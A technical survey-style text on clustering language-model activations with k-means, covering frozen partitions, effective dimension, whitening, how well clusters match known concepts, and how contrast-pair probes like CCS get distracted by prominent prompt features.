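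| Set-up | Equal noise | Effective dimension 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1,000 clusters | 2% | 0.2% |
| Llama, 8,000 clusters | 19% | 0.1% |
| Llama, 32,000 clusters | 94% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 tokens | practically all | 18% |
| Qwen, 500,000 tokens | 6% | 0.6% |
| Contrast pairs | practically all | 84% |

If activations had equal noise in all directions, k-means with 32,000 clusters on Llama would come close to the failure, and the smallest Qwen run would stay at its starting partition. If the effective dimension were 100 instead, nearly every sample in the Llama runs would change clusters. The effective dimension matters more for these studies than the number of coordinates.

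Most runs start from individual samples instead of a random partition, so their first clusters group samples that lie near the same starting point. Samples are less likely to leave these clusters than random ones, because this nearness helps keep them there in addition to their own pull on the centroid. The shares in the table therefore indicate whether self-influence alone can hold samples in place more reliably than they indicate how many samples move in a typical run.

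### What the proven bound covers

The published theorem applies to far smaller datasets than any in these studies. At d = 4,096, the bound of Lederman and colleagues, 2ⁿ · n · ρ^(d/4), is informative (below 1) only for up to 16 samples, even with unlimited noise and exactly equal clusters. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman also derive a rule of thumb for large n, a dimension of n³ ln 2 at very high noise, which gives a limit of 18 samples. Even their bound for a single preselected partition is uninformative above 34 samples.

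The smallest Qwen run has 10,000 tokens, for which the same rule would require about 700 billion dimensions. No real network has a layer close to that wide, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such a dataset.

Under the normal approximation, the limit for a single random partition is much higher. At d = 4,096 with equal noise, if the groups are weak or absent, a random split of 300 samples into two clusters has about a 97% chance of staying unchanged after the first step. With an effective dimension of 100, the limit for the same chance is about a dozen samples.

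### How unevenly activations vary

Reconstruction errors in the study by Shafran and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effective dimension. They reconstructed 10 million Wikipedia activations twice, once by replacing each with its nearest k-means centroid and once with their richer model, which adds ten directions of variation inside every region. The mean squared error of k-means was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the richer model, so the ten directions account for a substantial part of the variation that the centroids leave unexplained.

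In layer 18 of Gemma with 32,000 regions, for example, the errors per coordinate were 5.97 and 4.48. If both methods had the same regions, ten directions would hold 25% of the variance within a region, and the effective dimension could be at most 10/0.25², or about 160. The same calculation for the other numbers of regions, and for two further layers, gives limits between about 100 and 160. (For the fourth layer, the published errors have too few digits.)

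These limits are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The richer model draws its regions differently from k-means and fits regions and directions together, so some of its advantage may come from better regions. But the true value could also be well below the limit, because the ten directions need not be equally strong. Still, an effective dimension in the low hundreds is far below the 2,304 or 4,096 that equal noise would imply.

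Other measurements agree with this. In the image features that He and colleagues examined, 22 to 71 directions held 85% of the variance, which puts an upper limit of 30 to 98 on the effective dimension. This limit applies to the whole dataset, including differences between groups. It is relevant for a random starting partition, because every cluster then mixes all the groups and their differences add noise. For a single misplaced sample, the variation within a group matters instead.

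The distances between centres are also inconsistent with the simple mixture model. In 4,096 dimensions, group means with independent coordinates would be nearly equally far apart, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the average distance. In the model that Shafran and colleagues initialized with k-means centroids, the learned centres were 108 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 65. Some regions lie much farther out than others, as they would if a few coordinates were very large or some tokens had activation vectors with unusually large norms.

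The average distance of 108 is also large enough to make self-influence irrelevant for most pairs of regions. The largest k-means error in the study was 7.63 per coordinate, or about 17,600 summed over Gemma's 2,304 coordinates. Even with that much noise, 2T/δ² is only about 3 for a typical pair, so a misplaced sample would tend to return to the right cluster if the clusters held more than three samples. This may not hold for neighbouring regions, whose means can be much closer together.

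Groups that people define overlap more. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* scores each token by how strongly its activation points along a concept's direction. On one image dataset, at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belong to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens that do not. If both sets of scores were normal with the same spread, their means would be about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the groups also differed only along the concept's direction, and the noise were spread evenly over 100 directions, the threshold 2T/δ² would be about 60 samples per cluster. With noise spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, it would be about 2,500.

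The real scores do not fit this picture exactly. Scores outside the concept look roughly normal, but those inside have a long upper tail, so the gap comes mostly from a minority of tokens. These tokens are also harder to move to another cluster. A token's effect on its own centroid favors its current cluster by an amount that grows with its squared distance from the group mean, while the random part of the comparison grows only with the distance. A token three times as far out as usual has three times the usual margin, if its noise has the usual mix of directions. With 125 samples per cluster and an effective dimension of 100, that raises the margin from 0.6 to 1.9 standard deviations.

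### Intrinsic dimension is a different quantity

The formula uses effective dimension, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over directions. Researchers often report that activations have a low intrinsic dimension, but that number counts coordinates and should not be used in the formula. For example, Shafran and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Lee and colleagues and by Saglam and colleagues, for the view that language-model activations span many directions overall but have a low intrinsic dimension locally.

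Either the intrinsic or the effective dimension can be larger than the other. A closed curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, t, fixes the position of a point. But its effective dimension is 100, because it varies equally in 100 uncorrelated directions. By contrast, a cloud of points that varies greatly in one direction, with a trace of independent noise in 4,095 others, has an effective dimension of about 1 but, strictly speaking, an intrinsic dimension of 4,096.

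The margin depends only on the covariance, so samples on a strongly curved surface can still freeze even if its intrinsic dimension is low. The low intrinsic-dimension estimates for language models therefore make freezing less plausible only to the extent that the surfaces are also nearly flat within a cluster. The ten directions in Shafran and colleagues' model are better evidence on that point because they measure variance directly.

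### Normalization and whitening

Rescaling keeps a few large coordinates from dominating the distances, but it can also raise the effective dimension, which increases the effect of self-influence.

The mildest step is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the earlier example, where one coordinate has a thousand times the variance of each of the others, this raises the effective dimension from 26 to 4,096. But the coordinates of real activations are correlated, and this scaling doesn't remove the correlations, so the effective dimension usually stays below d.

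Specht and colleagues scale every activation to the same length. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* applies layer normalization, which gives each token's vector a fixed mean and variance across its coordinates, before it assigns tokens to codes. Both steps work on each token separately and reduce the extra influence of unusually long activations. They don't make different coordinates vary equally across tokens, and their effect on the effective dimension depends on the data.

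Whitening makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, which raises the effective dimension of the whole dataset to its maximum, d. If the data consist of two equal groups, with enough samples to estimate the covariance well, the total variance along the line between the two means is 1 after whitening. The separation between the means contributes δ²/4 of that variance, so δ² can't exceed 4, while T is at least d − 1. The threshold 2T/δ² is therefore at least about d/2, however far apart the groups were before whitening.

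Suppose a layer has 100 directions with a noise variance of 10 and 3,996 with a variance of 0.1, and two groups differ by δ² = 200 along one of the high-variance directions. Their means are 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the groups are easy to tell apart. Before whitening, the effective dimension of the noise is 195, and a misplaced sample tends to stay in its cluster only if the cluster has fewer than 14 samples. Whitening reduces δ² to 3.3 and raises T to about 4,095, so a misplaced sample now tends to stay in clusters of up to about 2,460 samples. In small clusters it does so reliably, because the effective dimension is now more than 4,000.

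The failure is worse with few samples. If the dataset has no more than d + 1 samples and none of them is redundant, full whitening places all of them at exactly the same distance from one another. Let 2L be the squared distance between any two samples. Each sample then has a squared distance of L(1 − 1/c) to its own centroid and L(1 + 1/c′) to any other, where c and c′ are the sizes of the two clusters, so every partition is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm. Hartigan's algorithm can't improve on any partition either, because the k-means objective is L(n − K) for every partition into K clusters. Fully whitening 100 contrast-pair activations in 4,096 dimensions therefore removes all the information that k-means could use.

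Analysts can avoid this by whitening only a few principal components. If they keep 50, the effective dimension can't exceed 50, and the two-cluster margin falls below one standard deviation once each cluster has more than 25 samples. The kept components have to include the directions in which the groups differ.

### Evidence from clustering runs on activations

Lederman and colleagues ran the direct experiments on frozen partitions, using simulated mixtures rather than activations. Experiments on activations offer only indirect evidence, and that evidence is mixed.

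*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* ran k-means with three random seeds on each of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It then removed the direction of the assigned centroid from the activation that determines the model's answer, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The scores were almost the same for all seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.003. Similar clusters would produce this result, but quite different partitions could too, because the score is an average over a whole test set. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the clusters depend on the random initialization.

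The same study found that the results of its own method, which learns a set of code vectors and assigns each token to the nearest one, depended on where those vectors started. By default, the vectors start spread over tokens that lie far apart. When the researchers instead drew the starting vectors at random from a uniform distribution, removing a concept from the RoBERTa model changed 29% of its predictions on movie reviews, compared with 46% under the default. For Qwen on news articles, the figure was higher with the random start, at 23% compared with 20%. The starting vectors therefore still affect the results after training, but this alone does not show that self-influence is the cause.

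Self-influence should be weak in that method. It processes tokens in small batches and updates each code vector as a moving average that keeps 99% of its previous value. Each token is compared with the code vectors before its batch updates them, so its latest contribution comes from the previous pass through the data and has shrunk since then. A token's weight in the average is a little under 60% of the usual 1/c with 100 batches per pass, and about 3% of 1/c with 500.

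Shafran and colleagues' full procedure also weakens the effect. They computed k-means centroids from 4 million activations, then used them as the starting point for a longer training run on 100 million. Most of those 100 million activations did not influence the original centroids. With 32,000 regions, the larger dataset also has about 3,100 activations per region instead of 125.

### Which set-ups are at risk

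The studies with 1,000 or 8,000 clusters on millions of activations do not meet the conditions for this failure. Even with equal noise, fewer than a fifth of the samples would stay in their clusters because of self-influence alone, and with an effective dimension near 100, self-influence would have almost no effect. Clustering could still reach ordinary poor fixed points, as in the six-point example, but this mechanism would not be the cause.

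With 32,000 clusters, whether activation datasets meet the conditions depends on preprocessing. The effective dimension of raw activations is probably too low for the average cluster to freeze. Whitening the full width of the layer would change that, because it brings the data close to the equal-noise column, where 94% of samples stay in a random partition.

Runs with a few dozen samples per cluster lie in between. At 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters, self-influence would hold nearly a fifth of the tokens in place even with an effective dimension of 100. The algorithm would still make progress, but more slowly and with a greater chance of stopping early. Adding tokens reduces the problem only if K does not rise along with them.

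Small studies with two clusters are the most vulnerable to this failure. With 100 samples and an effective dimension of 100, each sample has an 84% chance of staying where a random partition put it, unless the groups are clearly separated. A strong difference between the two versions of each input would overcome this. With 50 samples per cluster, a misplaced sample tends to stay only if the means are closer than a fifth of √T, but a random start can get stuck even when they are more than three times as far apart. For such small datasets, Hartigan's algorithm takes very little compute and removes the bias, provided that whitening has not made all distances equal.

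In large datasets, an average cluster size can also obscure small clusters. This matters because cluster sizes in activation studies vary widely, and a sample's pull on its centroid depends on the size of its own cluster. In a partition of 32,000 clusters that hold 125 samples on average, with an effective dimension of 100, each member of a random cluster of five has a more than 90% chance of staying there, whereas a member of a typical cluster almost always moves. Membership in the smallest clusters is therefore the most likely to depend on the starting partition, even when membership in the rest does not.

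## How well do clusters of activations match known concepts?

Clusters of activations match known concepts far better than random groups would. People find most clusters meaningful, many correspond to grammatical categories, and deleting a cluster's direction from an activation can change a model's answer. These results show that neighbouring activations have something in common, but rarely that the borders between clusters are real, because an arbitrary partition can also group neighbours.

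An arbitrary partition can be a random split, which ignores the activations, or a set of seed cells, which group each activation with the nearest of K randomly chosen ones. K-means produces seed cells if it starts from random samples and never moves its centers. Most published tests would detect a random split, but few would detect seed cells.

### From image segments to words

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that automates the search for concepts in image networks. ACE cuts images of one class into segments, runs the segments through the network and clusters their activations with k-means. For pictures of cars, one cluster might hold wheels and another road surface.

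Bäuerle and colleagues objected that ACE needs segmented images and labels. They used whole images and summarized each unit's activations over all positions, so that an animal counts as the same feature wherever it appears. They then clustered these summaries with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. They present the groups mainly through examples. One group, of sulphur butterflies, appears in similar form in two networks, Inception V3 and ResNet50. An accident of one clustering run is unlikely to explain this match, but a single example doesn't show how often groups recur.

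Dalvi and colleagues applied the approach to words in BERT, using agglomerative clustering to form 1,000 groups. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) then used such clusters to explain individual predictions with a method called LACOAT. Its main drawback is that it is slow. In the scaling test in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, LACOAT took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, while k-means processed 500,000 in about 7 minutes. This is one reason recent studies compare agglomerative clusters with k-means clusters and with codebooks, which are sets of vectors that a small network learns.

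### How people judged BERT's clusters

Dalvi and colleagues drew 279 of their 1,000 clusters at random, all from BERT's last layer, and asked three annotators whether each one was meaningful. After settling their disagreements, the annotators judged 243 clusters (87%) meaningful, so the share among all 1,000 is probably between 83% and 91%. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator accepted 87% of clusters, two of them would agree on about 78% by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed on roughly 91%.

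Annotators used a generous criterion, counting a cluster as meaningful if its words shared any linguistic relation, such as a topic, an ending, a hyphen or a position in the sentence. They could add a new label whenever no existing one fit, and they ended up with 174 labels, 152 of them semantic.

The paper's main text gives no comparable figure for groups formed in another way. A random split would surely have done badly, because about 200 unrelated words from the news rarely share anything a reader can name. In a seed cell, however, the words nearest to a randomly chosen football player's name would probably be other football players' names, and an annotator would accept that cell as readily as a real group.

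In the same survey, the annotators also looked at 187 clusters together with their siblings, the clusters that the algorithm would merge them with next. In 142 cases (76%), the combined group was meaningful too. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and decimal numbers in sums of money are sibling clusters that together form a cluster of decimal numbers. The border between them follows a real difference in use, but merging them also gives a meaningful cluster. The 87% therefore doesn't show that 1,000 is the right number of concepts, since a coarser partition might have scored about as well.

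### Agreement with grammatical labels

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories. They counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its tokens had that category's label.

| Type of label | Clusters that match |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Upper or lower case | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Grammatical categories from the CCG formalism | 87 |
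| Phrase type | 63 |
| WordNet categories | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |

After they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, about half of the clusters matched one.

A random split would not produce these numbers. An average cluster has about 210 tokens, and even if 80% of all tokens had the same label, fewer than one random cluster in a thousand would reach 90%. That calculation treats tokens as independent, but a word can occur up to ten times in the data and usually keeps its label, so the true chance is higher. In the extreme case, a cluster contains only 21 different words with ten tokens each. A label that half of all words carry would then reach 90% in about one random cluster in 9,000, and a label that 70% carry in just under 3% of them. The observed 23% for case and 30% for part of speech are well above that. Very small clusters can reach 90% more easily, but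 they can't account for hundreds of matches unless they are very common.

Repeated words matter more when the baseline is a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about grammar, but it would still produce similar activations for different occurrences of a word because they start from the same word vector. Clusters of repeated words would therefore have pure labels anyway. The comparison across layers partly makes up for the lack of this baseline. In the embedding layer, where context has had no effect, clusters mostly group words that share strings of letters. Matches with parts of speech and the other grammatical labels are rare in the lower layers and peak in the middle and upper ones. Word identity alone would not produce that rise, so the grammatical matches reflect what BERT computes from context.

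The labels are not fully independent of the clusters, because classifiers built on BERT, not human annotators, assigned the parts of speech, semantic tags, phrase types and CCG categories. If BERT represents a word unusually, both the classifier's label and the clustering may reflect this, which would raise the agreement between them.

Seed cells, which are built around randomly chosen activations, could match these labels too. If an activation's neighbours usually share its part of speech, a seed cell will contain mostly one part of speech whenever its seed lies well inside a region of nouns or verbs. The matches show that BERT's activation space is organized by grammar, but an analyst would have to score seed cells the same way to learn whether Ward's rule found better borders than random seeds do.

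Even when a cluster is meaningful to readers, its centroid may not work well as a concept vector, because it can be a poor summary of where the cluster's members lie. Dalvi and colleagues first tried to add new tokens to their clusters by assigning each token to the nearest centroid. This worked poorly, which they attribute to clusters with irregular, non-spherical shapes. A logistic regression classifier did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data.

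### Removing a cluster's direction

Agreement with labels doesn't show that the model uses what a cluster captures. The removal test in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* addresses this. If h is the activation from which the model reads its answer and v is the mean of its cluster, the test replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v.

The score is the resulting change in the model's confidence. The study covers four models and three tasks, with 400 clusters per method. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned for the tasks, while Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B received only a prompt. The tasks are classifying film reviews as positive or negative, classifying comments as toxic or harmless, and sorting news into four topics. The table averages the published scores.

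| Settings | K-means | Agglomerative (LACOAT) | Learned codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa, two classes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| BERT and RoBERTa, four classes | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama, all tasks | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, all tasks | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| All 12 settings | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The codebook has the highest average, and it has the largest change in 7 of the 12 settings. K-means has the largest change in the other 5 but the lowest average. Most of the gap between k-means and LACOAT comes from one case, BERT on news topics, where k-means scored 0.50 and the other two methods scored about 0.75.

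For the fine-tuned models, the scores are close to what a complete loss of class information would produce. If a model gives its answer a probability near 1 and the removal reduces that to chance, its confidence falls by about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. Nearly all the BERT and RoBERTa scores are within 0.04 of those values. Three quite different methods all reach this level, so the test can't be used to determine which of them has the better clusters.

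The score would probably not expose seed cells as arbitrary either. Fine-tuning pushes the activations of different classes apart, so the activations nearest to a random seed mostly belong to the seed's class. Their mean then points towards that class, and removing it should change the model's confidence about as much as removing the centroid of a carefully found cluster. This would also explain why the number of clusters made little difference. With RoBERTa on news topics, codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 vectors changed confidence by 0.72, 0.73 and 0.71. If the score depended on finding the right groups, halving or doubling their number should have mattered more.

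The effect of a random split is harder to predict. All its centroids lie near the overall mean, so the procedure would remove almost the same direction from every activation. If that direction doesn't separate the classes, the fine-tuned models' confidence would fall much less than it did. But activations often share a large common component, and removing it could disrupt a model even if it has nothing to do with any concept. For Llama, where k-means changed confidence by only 0.01 to 0.05, removing the direction of the overall mean might change it as much. The study's baselines are k-means and LACOAT, so it doesn't directly test either kind of arbitrary partition.

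The grouping method does matter in some settings. In a separate comparison on a newer Qwen model, the study also grouped tokens by their strongest feature in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few of its thousands of features. Removing the mean of such a group changed confidence on film reviews by 0.06, compared with 0.30 for the codebook. The test can therefore detect groupings that miss what the model uses, at least when scores are far from their limit.

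### Why different partitions can get the same score

The k-means scores in this removal test hardly vary between random seeds, but this is weak evidence that the clusters agree. Suppose the activations of one class scatter around a mean m, and their average squared distance from m equals the squared length of m. Two groups of 25 activations from that class, with no members in common, would then have similar centroids. Averaging reduces the squared length of the noise in each centroid to about 1/25 of its value for a single activation, so the cosine between the centroids is about 1/(1 + 1/25), or 0.96. Removing either centroid would therefore have nearly the same effect on the model.

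The score also depends only on the clusters that contain the activations used to produce the model's answers. Other tokens could move to different clusters between runs without changing the score.

A score can be stable across runs and still be low. On news topics with BERT, all three k-means runs scored within a thousandth of 0.50, far below the 0.75 that the other methods reached. Because 0.50 is not near the score's limit, the relevant centroids were probably much the same in each run. The runs may therefore have found similar clusters for those activations, but worse ones than LACOAT found. An analyst has to compare two partitions directly to learn whether they agree, for instance by computing the normalized mutual information (NMI) between runs.

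### People and language models as judges

Another test of clusters is whether they help someone understand a prediction. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* gave three language models (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) an input, the tested model's prediction and one cluster from each method, usually as a list of up to ten frequent tokens. These judges ranked the three clusters by how well they explained the prediction. With 50 inputs in each of the 12 settings, the codebook had the best average rank in 8 settings, LACOAT in 3 and k-means in only 1, Llama on news topics, where the judges' rankings agreed least.

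These rankings sometimes conflict with the removal scores. For BERT on toxic comments, removing k-means centroids narrowly had the largest effect (0.482) of the three methods, but the judges ranked the k-means clusters last. Evidently, a centroid can point in a direction that affects the model even when a reader learns little from the cluster's tokens. The published prompt has a field for each method's name, which could have influenced the judges if the real names appeared there.

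One of the three clusters will always rank first, so the ranking can't show whether any of them explains the prediction well. Adding a seed cell as a fourth candidate would have tested this with little extra work.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* tests a codebook that predicts a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's. People who saw visualizations of the codebook's concepts guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clusters. The clusters came from the agglomerative method of Yu and colleagues, so the result is not direct evidence about k-means. How good 54% is depends on the task, since random guessing gives 50% for film reviews or toxic comments and 25% for the four news topics. If the questions concerned two classes, the clusters hardly helped, and a random split would have scored about as well.

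The same study ran its own removal test. It identified the token that contributed most to a prediction, removed that token's concept from the representation of the whole sentence, and measured how often a simple classifier still predicted the right class. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell by 29% with agglomerative clusters and by 93% with the cross-layer codebook. Clustering caused the largest drop in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the cross-layer codebook did in 5.

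The 93% drop left an accuracy of 6% on a task with two classes. A classifier with no information about the class would still be right about half the time. This classifier gave the wrong answer almost every time, so the removal pushed activations across the decision boundary rather than simply erasing a concept. A larger drop therefore does not always indicate a cleaner concept.

As a control, the cross-layer study also removed random directions. This is a weak control because removing a random direction from a 768-dimensional vector deletes, on average, only 1/768 of its squared length, which should barely affect the classifier. The centroid of a random split of the activations would be a stricter control because it points in a direction the activations share.

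### Picking the best of a thousand centroids

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* compares k-means centroids with human-labelled concepts, such as objects in photographs, materials, parts of an argument in school essays, and emotions in online comments. It scores each token by the dot product of its activation with a centroid, and counts the concept as present in an image or text if the highest token score exceeds a threshold. It measures performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are detected).

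Clusters come without names, so the study matches each concept to whichever of the 1,000 centroids has the highest F1 on validation data, then reports that centroid's F1 on separate test data. The table shows the results for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and for the text side of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The last column gives results for the best-matching features of sparse autoencoders, which the study took from CLIP for images and from another model, Gemma, for text.

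| Dataset | K-means centroid | Mean of labelled examples | Trained linear separator | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| OpenSurfaces, materials | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Pascal, objects and their parts | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| PERSUADE, school essays | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| El Capitan, software reviews | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
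| GoEmotions, online comments | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The baseline for these scores is the F1 of a detector that always answers "yes", which is 2p/(1 + p) when a share p of the samples contains the concept. In an earlier version of the study, this baseline is 0.32 for COCO, 0.34 for OpenSurfaces, 0.38 for Pascal and 0.10 for GoEmotions. The k-means centroids score well above it on all four datasets, and on most they do about as well as an average of labelled examples, although k-means uses no labels. Their lead over sparse autoencoders is less certain, because the k-means result could come from the best of several layers, while a pretrained autoencoder was available for only one layer of each model.

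Choosing the best of many candidates can inflate a score in two ways, the first of which is luck. A detector that guesses by coin flip is right on about 50 of 100 validation samples, but the best of 1,000 such detectors is right on about 66. Its accuracy falls back to about 50% on new data, so the separate test set removes this kind of inflation.

Test data can't remove the second kind, which comes from having many directions to choose from that carry real information. Suppose 1% of all tokens belong to a concept. Among 1,000 random seeds, about ten will be tokens of that concept, and the chance that none will be is below 1 in 20,000. Some seed cell will therefore sit inside the region where the concept is common, and the search will find it. For a concept with 0.1% of the tokens, the chance that no seed hits it rises to 37%. A partition made entirely of seed cells could thus offer a plausible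 match for every concept except the rare ones.

Picking the best match from many centroids raises the score a little even when the split is random. The study centres the activations first, so the centroids of a random split point in nearly random directions. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the best of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.32 with the concept's direction. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the cosine is 0.05. Both values are too low to explain scores close to those of labelled averages.

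The detection rule also makes a match easier. A detector needs only one high-scoring token per image or text, and for linear separators on Llama, detection worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of a concept's tokens exceeded the threshold. A centroid can therefore score well by capturing a small, typical part of a concept. For example, a cluster of tokens from "thank you" might detect most grateful comments but miss most of the tokens that annotators marked as grateful. A high score shows only that one cell is a good indicator of the concept.

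The study's results suggest that clusters match concepts better when there are more clusters to choose from. For vectors that summarize a whole image or text, the study used 50 clusters instead of 1,000, and the centroids scored further below the labelled averages. On COCO with CLIP, the centroids scored 0.58 and the labelled averages 0.68. On Pascal, the scores were 0.65 and 0.72, and some of the 83 concepts had to share a centroid because there were only 50. The two kinds of vectors also differ in other ways, so the smaller number of clusters may explain only part of the gap.

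Even when there are many clusters to choose from, none may match a given concept. The earlier version of the study included artificial paragraphs, about half of which contained one sarcastic sentence. For Gemma, the best k-means centroid scored 0.66, the same as always answering "yes", while a trained separator reached 0.81, so the activations contained information about sarcasm that no cluster isolated. By contrast, centroids scored 0.99 or higher on computer-generated images of a single coloured shape.

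### Which results exclude an arbitrary partition

The table lists a verdict on each result for each kind of arbitrary partition. "Open" means that such a partition might have scored about as well.

| Result | Random split | Seed cells |
|---|---|---|
| People find 87% of BERT clusters meaningful | very probably excluded | open |
| 30% of BERT clusters match a part of speech | excluded | open |
| Removing centroids from BERT and RoBERTa erases most confidence | probably excluded | open |
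| Removing k-means centroids from Llama changes confidence slightly | open | open |
| People guess 54% of predictions from clusters | open | open |
| K-means centroids detect labelled concepts in images and text | very probably excluded | open |

A k-means run can end in seed cells, but agglomerative clustering has no random start, so seed cells are only a baseline for its clusters. The open entries leave unknown whether seed cells would match the published scores, and k-means may well do better. None of these comparisons measured the difference, so they can't distinguish real groups from useful cells with arbitrary borders.

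## What do clusters show when activations overlap or vary continuously?

K-means can return the same clusters from every starting point and still miss the groups an analyst wants. One activation represents many concepts at once, but a partition gives it a single label, so the clusters follow whichever property varies most. Where a property varies continuously, k-means divides its range into cells that describe new data well even though their borders are arbitrary.

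### One label for several concepts

Suppose an analyst clusters activations from texts that are English or French and positive or negative, with all four combinations equally common. Language shifts each activation by ±2 units along one axis, and sentiment shifts it by ±1 unit along a perpendicular axis. The four combinations then lie at the corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±1), and there are three ways to divide them into two pairs.

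| Two clusters | Average squared distance to the centroid | NMI with language | NMI with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English / French | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive / negative | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive English and negative French / the other two | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The best partition follows language and contains no information about sentiment, although a straight line would separate positive from negative texts perfectly. Lloyd's algorithm can also stop at the sentiment split. It does so in a third of runs that start from two random samples in different corners, and in a tenth of runs that start with k-means++. An analyst who keeps the run with the lowest objective will discard the runs that found sentiment.

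In general, splitting on a concept lowers the average squared distance by p(1 − p)D², where p is the share of samples that have the concept and D is the distance between the means with and without it. The reduction is 4 for language and 1 for sentiment. For a concept that occurs in 1% of the samples, D must be five times as large as for an evenly split concept to give the same reduction. The best split can also fall along a property that varies continuously and forms no groups. Cutting a normally distributed property with variance s² at its mean lowers the average squared distance by 2s²/π. If text length varied along a third direction with a variance above 6.3, the best two clusters would be long and short texts.

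With four clusters, k-means recovers all four combinations, and the analyst can merge them by language or by sentiment. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional independent two-valued concept. Fifteen such concepts have 32,768 combinations, more than the 32,000 clusters in the largest runs described so far. The clusters then separate activations by the few strongest concepts, and each weaker concept is spread across all the clusters.

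Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a theoretical reason to expect this overlap. They model text as the product of hidden concepts and study the vector from which a language model predicts the next token. Under their assumptions, this vector is approximately

f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the log probability of every value of every concept given the text x, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant vector. They assume, among other things, that a text almost determines its concepts and that single tokens differ little in the concepts they imply. If that holds, all concepts contribute to an activation at the same time.

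### Contrast pairs and the most prominent feature

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to extract a language model's knowledge without using any correct answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned each question into a contrast pair, one version answered "Yes" and the other "No". They subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the answer word would not dominate. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. They hoped this direction would represent truth.

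Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS criterion perfectly. They also tested whether CCS, PCA and two-cluster k-means could recover the sentiment of film reviews. All three methods did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. For the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). K-means and PCA separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead, as did CCS for many of its random starts. Sentiment was still visible in the activations, but as a weaker grouping.

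A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the methods may only have detected whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched.

It is not obvious why a word that appears in both versions of a pair should affect the difference between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents combinations of features. In simplified form, let the difference between the two versions be F + A for banana prompts and F + B for shed prompts, plus or minus a truth term k. If the two words are equally common, subtracting the overall means removes F + (A + B)/2. What remains is

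± (A − B)/2 ± k,

with independent signs. These are two independent binary concepts of unequal strength, as in the example of language and sentiment, and k-means splits on the stronger one.

One of the weaker 2023 results came from an experiment in which the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers, but k-means and PCA still mostly found the correct topic. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate.

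Averaging the two versions of each pair cancels the truth term but keeps the distracting word, so clusters of these averages reveal the distraction. Laurito and colleagues clustered these averages with the density-based algorithm HDBSCAN, subtracted the means separately within each cluster and then searched for truth as before. With random words in the prompts, average accuracy on the model Mistral-7B rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for the first principal component. A classifier trained on the correct labels reached 0.94.

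Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found the same basic problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems where a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation lowered their accuracy by at most about 5 points, and a change of tense by at most about 2. Nearly all methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Combining many predictors helped only partly, and cluster normalization did not change the overall conclusion. Canavan and colleagues did not test k-means, but it behaved much like PCA in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

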